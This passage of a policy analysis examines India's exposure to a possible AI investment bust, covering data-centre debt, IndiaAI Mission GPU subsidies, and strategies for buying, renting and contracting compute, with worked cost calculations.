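| Google in Visakhapatnam | $15 billion | facing objections over water and wildlife |
| Yotta in Greater Noida and Mumbai | over $2 billion | planned for August 2026 |
| Colocation by March 2030 | about 7,500 MW | Crisil's forecast |
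| Investment commitments by the end of 2025 | over $126 billion | announcements |

The Nxtra figures come from an interview, *Ashish Arora, Chief Executive Officer, Nxtra by Airtel*. The Yotta figures come from *AI infra is capital-intensive and complex*, Chowdhary's interview with Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta. Gupta plans to fill the sites with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips.

Crisil expects the expansion to cost more than 3 trillion rupees (roughly $30 billion) over four fiscal years, or about $5 million for each of the 6,000 MW added. Filling one megawatt with B200s at the $60,000 each assumed earlier would cost about $33 million, so Crisil's estimate must exclude most of the chips, which tenants would buy. This helps explain why the announced investments are so much larger than Crisil's figure. They also cover many years and include some projects that will never be built.

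OrissaPost's *How Prepared* notes that the central government's 2026–27 budget offers tax holidays of about 21 years. The exemption runs until 2047 and goes to foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. States including Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh have their own policies or investment packages, and states compete for developers with cheap land, tax breaks and promises of more electricity. Much of this support therefore goes to capacity for foreign customers, who could leave in a bust.

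Electricity and water may limit the build-out before money does. Saklani and Kapoor cite projections that data centres' share of India's electricity demand will rise from about 0.8% to more than 2.5%. They expect water use to grow from roughly 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, about a quarter of what Mumbai's public system supplies in a year. National totals understate the strain, because Mumbai and Chennai have about two-thirds of the capacity and many sites are in regions already short of water.

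Residents and campaigners have begun to object. In Visakhapatnam, officials classed a large AI data centre as a building project and approved it without a public hearing. Opponents challenged its environmental clearance. An OrissaPost editorial sceptical of the whole strategy points out that the Netherlands, Ireland and Singapore restricted new data centres for a time, and that India's electricity distribution is already weak.

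### Taking over failed data centres in India

The buyer of a failed data centre in India would avoid most of these difficulties. The machines would already be in the country, with power and cooling, and could handle data that Indian rules require to stay there.

There is no surplus infrastructure for India to buy yet. IMA India, a business research firm, finds no sign of empty data centres anywhere, and vacancy in the main markets is very low.

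If developers did fail, the courts might take too long. India's Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code of 2016 allows 330 days to rescue or sell a bankrupt company, but cases often last about two years. That delay would do little harm to a building, but it would use up 40% of a GPU's five-year life. A buyer would do better to agree terms with the lenders early, or to make sure the machines keep running during the case.

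India would also gain less than the buyer if a failed Indian data centre were sold cheaply. When Reliance bought FLAG, foreign creditors and shareholders had already taken the losses. But if an Indian bank lends 80 rupees to an Indian data centre and recovers 30, the new owner's saving is largely the bank's loss. India as a whole gains only if the new owner runs the site better or makes it cheap enough for others to use, or if foreign shareholders bore part of the loss.

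### Mittal's hope for diverted projects

Sunil Bharti Mittal hopes India will gain new projects from an American slowdown. He told NDTV on November 13 that the AI boom could face a shakeout but "superintelligence is here to stay". On that view, companies will still want data centres, and India could offer them room to build.

Mittal has a stake in the outcome. In Business Standard's *From bicycle parts to satellites* (2026), he describes plans to take Airtel, his group's telecoms company, into AI and sovereign cloud (cloud services under national control). Airtel also owns Nxtra and is a partner in Google's Visakhapatnam project. Airtel would profit from more foreign tenants even if compute got no cheaper for Indian users.

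Whether he is right depends on why American companies slow down. If voters and regulators block sites in Virginia or Texas, Amazon and Microsoft will still have money to spend, and India may get some of their projects. Compute Forecast's *America’s Political AI Backlash Is India’s Opportunity, But Not a Guarantee* (2026) makes this case, and adds that India would need strategic commitments to keep the investment. But if companies slow down because they can't borrow or can't find customers, they will probably cut foreign projects as well. The bust in the column is this second kind of slowdown. A severe bust would therefore bring India cheaper machines but fewer new projects, so a planner should not count on getting cheap machines and new projects at the same time.

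India would also have competitors. EconoTimes reports that SoftBank has committed to develop 5,000 MW of AI data centres in France, more than three times India's total capacity. The new American licence requirements might push some projects from Malaysia or Singapore to India, but they exempt qualifying US-headquartered companies that file reports. Amazon can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, and the companies most likely to move projects to India are smaller cloud companies based outside the US.

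By mid-November there was no evidence that investment had begun to shift. EconoTimes describes Mittal's view as a forecast and says the figures show only existing capacity and planned growth.

### Is the debt in India and the demand in California?

The strongest warning about India's own exposure is The Core's July 2026 column *India’s Data Centre Demand Curve is in California. The Debt Lives Here*. It argues that Indian lenders are financing AI data centres based on forecasts by American technology companies, many of which have not signed leases. If those companies change their minds, Indian banks will lose money.

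The part about debt is plausible. Indian developers are mostly data-centre landlords, property companies and the infrastructure arms of conglomerates. According to The Core, they borrow three or four rupees for every rupee of their own. The lenders include the State Bank of India, large private banks, and PFC and REC, two state-owned companies that traditionally financed the power sector. Foreign investors tend to buy shares. The Canadian pension fund CPP, for example, has committed a billion Canadian dollars to a partnership with the Indian operator CtrlS.

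On those terms, debt pays for 75–80% of a project, so lenders start to lose money once the project is worth less than about four-fifths of its cost.

The claim about demand is weaker. According to Crisil, customers have contracted for more than 95% of the capacity under construction. The Core's warning is mainly about AI data halls that have no tenant yet, many of which have only been announced, and it accepts that contracted tenants support a large share of the pipeline. Developers usually draw their loans as they build, so the contracts probably cover most of what Indian lenders have at risk today, and the danger lies mainly in the next round of loans.

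A foreign tenant can protect an Indian bank. If Microsoft signs a fifteen-year lease in Hyderabad and then doesn't need the space, it still owes the rent. A lease with a neocloud or a start-up offers much less protection, and Crisil's 95% doesn't show how many tenants are of that kind.

The Core also makes American finance look safer than it is. It presents Meta's Hyperion campus as an example of risk isolated from the rest of the financial system. But Meta guarantees much of the site's value, hyperscalers have borrowed heavily since 2024, and American banks lend large sums to the private credit funds that are supposed to absorb the losses.

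The column gives no total for Indian loans, but Crisil's forecast allows a rough estimate. If developers borrow 80% of the 3 trillion rupees, they will owe 2.4 trillion. Indian banks have lent about 200 trillion rupees in all, so even if they supplied the full amount, it would be a little over 1% of their lending. Losing half of it would hurt lenders, especially specialised ones such as PFC and REC. But the damage would be far smaller than in India's last banking crisis, when bad loans reached more than 11% of bank lending in 2018 after a boom in power, steel and road projects.

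Chip purchases could change that estimate. A thousand megawatts of B200s would cost about $33 billion, as much as all 6,000 MW of buildings in Crisil's forecast. If Indian companies bought GPUs on that scale with bank loans, the exposure would roughly double, and the chips securing the loans would lose their value within a few years. The Core is right to distinguish landlords, whose tenants own the chips, from operators that borrow to buy their own. It also notes that operators would struggle to fall back on Indian customers, because the IndiaAI Mission offers GPUs at a subsidised 65 to 100 rupees an hour.

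Developers could get into trouble even if demand kept growing. IMA India imagines AI demand growing by 15% a year when investors had planned for 30 or 40%. Over four years, demand would grow 1.7-fold at 15% and 3.3-fold at 35%, so data centres built for the faster growth would be little more than half full. Borrowers would struggle most when they had to refinance, and The Core expects construction loans from 2024 and 2025 to come up for renewal from 2028–29.

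Some operators are already cautious. Sharad Agarwal, chief executive of Sify Infinit Spaces, told Reuters that the company would keep its expansion "responsible and calculated" to limit its exposure to a possible bubble (*Indian data center operator Sify Infinit Spaces bets on AI boom*).

### Cancelled projects and unused power lines

When a developer cancels an unfinished data centre, it leaves little that anyone else can use. Towns lose the construction jobs, and state governments may have already assigned the land and started building roads and substations.

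Several states have also promised data centres dedicated power lines and guaranteed supply. If the centres never open, the state electricity distributors must still pay for the lines and any power they have contracted to buy, and The Core expects them to pass these costs on to other consumers. States could limit these losses by asking developers for deposits or exit fees before construction starts, as some American regulators are considering.

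### Shares, start-ups and exports

On November 14 the economist Joseph Stiglitz told a conference in India that he believed the AI investment bubble would break, according to Hindustan Times' *AI bubble will break; India should be worried* (2026). India's stock market has less to lose directly than America's because few large Indian companies depend on AI. Fund managers quoted in Aiyar's *ChatGPT’s billions meet bubble babel* (2026) complained in October that this had caused Indian shares to miss much of the boom. But in a panic, foreign investors often sell whatever they can, including shares in companies unrelated to AI.

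Start-ups would feel a shortage of money sooner. Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the Indian brokerage Zerodha, advised founders in October to raise capital at once because 2027 could be difficult. Hindustan Times' *‘Raise capital now’* (2026) gives his estimate that companies invest about $1 trillion a year in AI, against revenue of $100 billion to $200 billion. The start-ups that could make best use of cheap GPUs might therefore be unable to afford to rent them.

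Technology exports are probably India's largest exposure to a bust. India sells more than $200 billion of software and related services abroad each year, over half of it to the United States. American clients tend to delay spending on these services when their business weakens. After the dot-com bust, growth in India's software exports roughly halved, but the industry was young and exports still rose.

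A rough comparison shows how much a fall could matter. Suppose Indian users rented 100,000 H100s around the clock, and the rent dropped from $2.95 an hour to $0.67, the level at which an H100 would only just compete with a full-price B200. They would save

100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.28 ≈ $2.0 billion a year

A 10% fall in technology exports would cost India at least $20 billion a year, ten times what it would save on GPU rent. This comparison leaves out the value a clinic or software company creates with a GPU, which may be far more than it saves on rent. It also counts every lost dollar of exports as a loss, although some of the workers would find other jobs. Even so, cheap compute would have to produce a great deal of new business to make up for a serious American recession.

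American companies would have access to the same cheap compute. Some would use it to automate work they now send to Bengaluru or Hyderabad, so part of the fall in exports could outlast the recession.

Exports would also fall before most of the equipment became cheap, because American clients can postpone a contract within months, while lenders may take years to sell a failed data centre. Indian companies that wait for the lowest prices could by then have spent their reserves getting through the downturn.

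## How India could prepare

Most of the planning that the Mint column urged has to happen while compute is still expensive, because grid connections, public services and trained staff take years to arrange, and a cheap GPU may be worth running for only three or four years. Nobody knows whether a bust will come, so the safest preparations are those that would be useful even without one.

### Takshashila's "productive bubble"

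Goswami's July 2026 paper for the Takshashila Institution, a policy institute in Bengaluru, sets out a detailed plan for India. He calls the AI boom a productive bubble because investors will probably lose money while the infrastructure outlasts the companies that paid for it.

He explains the overbuilding as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. In his version, two rival companies score 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both invest heavily. If only one invests, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each company does better by investing, whatever its rival does, so both invest and score 2. An executive can therefore believe that the industry is overspending and still have good reason to spend more.

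Goswami identifies the constraint as diffusion, the speed at which organisations adopt a technology. A hospital, for example, has to connect AI to its old computer systems, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Better chips do little to speed this up, so revenue may arrive too late for the companies that borrowed.

Slow adoption also weakens Goswami's argument that India could use what a bust leaves behind. He assumes that companies spread the cost of infrastructure over 10 to 15 years, but most of the money goes on servers with much shorter lives. If Indian organisations take a decade to adopt AI, today's chips will be scrap by then, and only the buildings, power supply and open-weight models will be left. The slower India expects adoption to be, the more money it should shift from buying chips to removing obstacles to using them.

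### Whether cheap compute finds users

The IndiaAI Mission already sells compute far below the market price. India's cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion. *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari, 2026) puts the compute portion at 45.7 billion rupees, or 44%. Companies bid to supply GPUs at an hourly price, and the government subsidises the users it approves.

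The GPU count in the table comes from Bhandari, and the bids come from Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The price for users comes from Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), and the usage figures come from ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

| Measure | Figure |
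|---|---|
| GPUs by late 2025 | about 38,000 (initial goal: 10,000) |
| Average lowest bid | about 115 rupees per GPU-hour |
| Lowest bid for an H100 | about 140 rupees per GPU-hour |
| Price to approved users | about 65 rupees per GPU-hour |
| Projects approved by August 2026 | 237 |
| GPU-hours approved by August 2026 | 9.3 million |

An opinion article in Rising Kashmir gives a higher count of more than 58,000 GPUs, which may include machines on order.

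Approved users already pay about what they might pay in a severe bust. Their price of roughly 70 US cents is close to the 67 cents at which an H100 would only just compete with a full-price B200. Even so, demand has been modest. The approved hours would occupy each of the 38,000 GPUs for about ten days. Actual use is probably higher, because suppliers can have other customers and the total may leave out grants to the 20 teams building Indian models. But in October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government has agreed to let suppliers sell to customers abroad at commercial rates until Indian demand picks up.

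Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies had funding but could not get enough chips, memory and power. *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) described delayed projects and rising costs. These reports and the earlier account could both be true, because 12,896 of the 18,693 GPUs in the mission's first round were H100s, while a start-up may want newer chips, or hundreds of connected ones at short notice.

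Waiting times would help explain the mismatch. If start-ups wait months while GPUs sit idle, the application process is at fault and cheaper hardware will not help. The government's August reply to parliament, as ANI reported it, included the numbers of projects and hours but not applicants' waiting times.

The government is nevertheless adding 10,000 GPUs, and this time it will buy five years of computing from the winning bidders and pass it on to users. If the GPUs ran around the clock, they would supply 438 million GPU-hours over five years, 47 times what the mission had approved by August. At 115 rupees an hour, that would cost about 50 billion rupees, more than the mission's original compute budget. The purchase makes the suppliers' income safer, but the government will bear the loss if the GPUs sit idle or prices fall.

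Rising Kashmir fairly objects to the subsidy because the state cannot control what GPUs will be worth. The article also says that 65 rupees an hour is well below what the hardware costs to run, but on the earlier assumptions, electricity, space and staff for an H100 cost about 34 cents an hour, roughly half the subsidised price. The price falls short only once the cost of buying the chip is included.

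### Choosing public and research uses

By July 2026 the mission had identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). By August, the mission's hackathons and challenges had put only 20 AI tools into public institutions. The government can spread its effort across all 762 uses or concentrate on a few services that many ministries need, such as speech recognition in Indian languages.

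Working separately, 62 ministries would each have to solve the same problems of data and liability, although each knows its own needs and a small failed project wastes little. Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment* also argues for concentrating compute, because India has too little to spread thinly among projects seeking subsidies. If the list of uses keeps growing but the number of people served does not, the policy is failing.

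A shared service would need little hardware. Suppose 100 million people each received 5,000 tokens of answers a day, or several pages of text, from an open-weight model that an H100 can run at 12 million tokens an hour. That would keep about 1,700 H100s fully busy. Because demand would vary through the day, the service might need 3,500, less than a tenth of the mission's GPUs. Text in Indian languages often takes more tokens, but even twice as many GPUs would be less than a fifth of the mission's total.

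Goswami wants India to adapt open-weight models using Indian languages, legal texts, health records and farming data. This costs far less than developing a leading model from scratch, and the adapted model would still work if its original developer went bankrupt. Policy Circle would rather have the government fund a new Indian model and let companies adapt it later. That would give India more control over how the model was made, but the model would fall behind unless the government kept paying for new versions.

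Sarvam, an Indian company with subsidised access to GPUs, built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, then announced a service that would also run other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Critics asked whether a company should use public support this way. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider the question legitimate but blame government policy for backing selected companies without building the industry around them.

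Sarvam's customers may just want the best model for the job. A Chinese model running on Indian machines doesn't have to send data to China, although India should test it for bias and hidden flaws. If the government wants subsidised companies to develop Indian models, it should say so in the grant terms.

Goswami also proposes extending India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which private companies build services. His example is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets customers of different banks pay one another through any participating app. For AI, the government would set common standards for connecting software, recording decisions, moving data between suppliers and deciding who is liable for errors. Private companies and open-source projects would provide the models, and Goswami rejects a state-owned AI company.

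These standards would cost little and be useful even without a bust. But they could make it easier to connect a hospital to an AI system without making the system safe to use there. It is easy to check whether a payment has arrived, but an AI system can give a convincing wrong answer in the correct format.

Research institutes could use old GPUs for work other than AI. The National Supercomputing Mission had 40 machines with a combined 68 petaflops (68 million billion calculations a second) by September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). If that figure refers to the high-precision arithmetic many simulations need, about 1,000 H100s would match it on paper. An old H100 could suit some scientists better than the newer B300, which is much slower at such arithmetic because Nvidia designed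 it for AI.

Sahdev thinks India should spend less on compute and more on data, because competition will make compute cheaper without Indian subsidies. He is right about the long-run cost of AI, but rents for the same GPUs rose in 2026, and a start-up that needs one now cannot wait for prices to fall. His case for data is stronger. Recordings of people speaking India's less common languages will still be useful after today's GPUs have been scrapped, and India can collect them whether or not there is a bust.

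### Securing power and sites

India can reserve land and grid connections for cheap chips in advance or wait until it has a buyer for the chips. Reserving early would save the buyer time, but an unused connection ties up electricity that a factory could have used.

India could limit this waste by building sites for ordinary computing that can also take AI equipment. The government could withdraw a reservation if nobody had signed up to use the site after two years. It should also avoid adding to demand for water where it is already scarce.

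Hindustan Times' *The AI race* (2026) suggests using large-scale storage to turn India's surplus daytime solar power into a steady supply for data centres. The 10,000 B200s from the earlier example need 25 megawatts, or 600 megawatt-hours a day. If solar panels powered them directly for eight hours a day, batteries would supply 400 megawatt-hours over the other sixteen. At an assumed $150 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost $60 million.

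That is a tenth of the chips' price when new, but a third of their price after a 70% fall. As chips get cheaper, power makes up more of the total bill. Panels and batteries would also last longer than the chips, although the site would still need the grid during cloudy weeks in the monsoon.

### Owning or renting

A GPU's owner pays for it even when it is idle, so owning makes sense only for steady work. Under the earlier assumptions, a $60,000 B200 costs about $2.01 an hour in capital, space and staff, plus 23 cents an hour for electricity when it is busy. The table shows how much of the time a B200 must be busy before owning costs less than renting by the hour.

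| Situation | Purchase price | Rent per hour | Busy time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents at their November 28 level | $60,000 | $9.52 | 22% |
| Rents fall 70% after the purchase | $60,000 | $2.86 | 76% |
| Chips bought after a 70% fall in both | $18,000 | $2.86 | 29% |

Owning chips looks very attractive at November's rents if a buyer can get new ones at that price, but the advantage depends on rents staying high and the chips staying busy. An Indian agency that bought before a bust might have to use its chips three-quarters of the time to match the rental price.

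Goswami would move the mission's compute budget from training models to running them, with clusters in Hyderabad, Mumbai and Chennai. This would make ownership less risky, because a public service used every day has steadier demand than a training run lasting a few weeks. In *India’s AI Infrastructure Bet Faces Its First Real Test*, Forrester similarly expects companies to split their work between Indian data centres and hyperscalers. Agencies should publish how busy their GPUs are. If an agency's GPU use stays below the break-even level for several months, it should rent the GPUs out or stop buying more.

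### The case for building capacity now

Bhandari, a fellow at Carnegie India, disputes the assumption that India can always buy or rent what it needs. The Biden administration's now-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule exempted 18 countries, but not India. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026, none was Indian. The US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to another model, Fable 5.

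If India relies on renting American machines during a bust, the US government could restrict access in the year when rents are lowest. Some domestic capacity is therefore worth having even when it costs more than renting, especially for services such as tax collection or emergency calls.

Bhandari wants India to make something other countries need, not just buy more GPUs. The Dutch company ASML does this with the machines that print the most advanced chips. He suggests advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory closely in a single unit. India could start with the layer that connects them, which factories can make with older technology that is largely free of American export controls. The government had approved 12 semiconductor projects by August 2026, and three had begun commercial production.

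A chip-packaging industry would take years to build and would not by itself give India AI chips. It would also suffer in the bust that made GPUs cheap, because chip companies would cut their orders. It is a reasonable long-term investment but a poor hedge against a bust. Used GPUs and downloaded open-weight models would protect India sooner, since a foreign government would find it much harder to take them away than to cut off an online service.

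### Setting price triggers

Buyers often hesitate in a crash because prices might fall further. The government could decide in advance at what prices to buy, or leave the decision to officials at the time. A published rule would protect officials from blame if prices fell again after a purchase, but it could force them to buy chips nobody needs any more.

The rule should compare the cost of useful work, such as a million tokens, on an old GPU with the cost on the best new chip. An old GPU gets cheaper whenever a better one appears, and a buyer who mistook that for a glut could end up with obsolete machines. In a glut, new chips would also sell below their list price and data centres would have empty space.

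If a ministry buys in stages, it doesn't have to guess the lowest price. Suppose it wants 3,000 B200 chips and agrees to buy 1,000 when the price reaches $40,000, another 1,000 at $30,000 and the rest at $20,000. If the price fell to $30,000 and then recovered, the ministry would own 2,000 chips at an average of $35,000, whereas it would own none if it had waited for $20,000. H100 rental prices rebounded in this way after October 2025.

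A rule to buy when prices fall to a set level will not help if the ministry is still drafting its tender when they do. Officials could approve suppliers, sites and imports of used machines in advance.

### Contracts that allow switching

A user that rents must decide how long to fix the price. Suppose three years of compute cost 300 under a fixed contract. Renting year by year costs 100 at first, with a 30% chance that a bust halves the price for the last two years. If the price otherwise stays level, the expected cost of renting is

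0.3 × (100 + 50 + 50) + 0.7 × (100 + 100 + 100) = 270

Yearly rental is cheaper on average by 30. But without a bust the price might rise. If it is p in each of the last two years, renting costs as much as the fixed contract when

0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × (100 + 2p) = 300

which gives p ≈ 121. A rise of more than about 21% would therefore wipe out the advantage. That could easily happen. After a 40% rise, like the one in H100 rents by spring 2026, renting would cost 326 on average, and a bust would need a 44% chance of happening to justify it.

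A better contract would cap the price but let the user pay the market price if it falls below the cap. In the example, this clause saves the user 100 in a bust, so it is worth 30 if the chance of a bust is 30%. A supplier who thought the chance was only 10% might sell it for little more than 10. The user should pay monthly, because a supplier in debt may go bankrupt in a bust, when the user would need the clause.

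The mission's five-year purchases resemble the fixed contract. A clause that lowered the price when market prices fell would protect the government, but lenders would be less certain that suppliers could repay them. Fixing the price for the first two years and reviewing it annually for the other three would split the risk.

In addition to the problem of price, a user can become stuck with a supplier's software. Goswami recommends that government contracts require data and model outputs in open formats, more than one supplier for large projects, and an open-source fallback for critical services. He expects several current AI suppliers to fail or be taken over if the boom ends badly.

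Such terms cost money. Two suppliers may each offer a smaller discount than a sole supplier would, and a small department may not have the staff to manage both. Once a year, large services should at least practise moving to another supplier, because the right to switch is useless if engineers cannot complete the move.

### Paying for the people

Forrester warns that India has few people who can run B200-generation systems. A cluster of thousands of GPUs needs engineers who can find faulty machines, schedule work and restart failed jobs. India can train many beginners or pay for a smaller number of experienced operators. Beginners cost less and will be useful across the economy, but a new graduate cannot safely run a large cluster alone.

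By July 2026 the mission had awarded 686 fellowships to students and approved 543 data and AI laboratories, many of them for smaller cities, which is a sensible way to train beginners. Hiring experienced operators would also cost little compared with the equipment. The 10,000 B200s would cost about $176 million a year in capital, space and staff, even when idle. Another 50 engineers at $50,000 each would add $2.5 million, and they would cover that cost if they kept the GPUs busy for an extra 1.4% of the time.

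If machines sit idle while many users wait for access, India probably bought the hardware before it had the staff to run it. Skilled operators may also leave for better-paid jobs abroad, so public agencies may need to pay them more than ordinary government salaries.

Goswami thinks India's IT services companies are well placed to help organisations fit AI into their daily work. If a bust led American clients to cut their spending, those companies would have idle staff. Ministries with projects and contracts ready could then hire these teams just as compute was getting cheaper.
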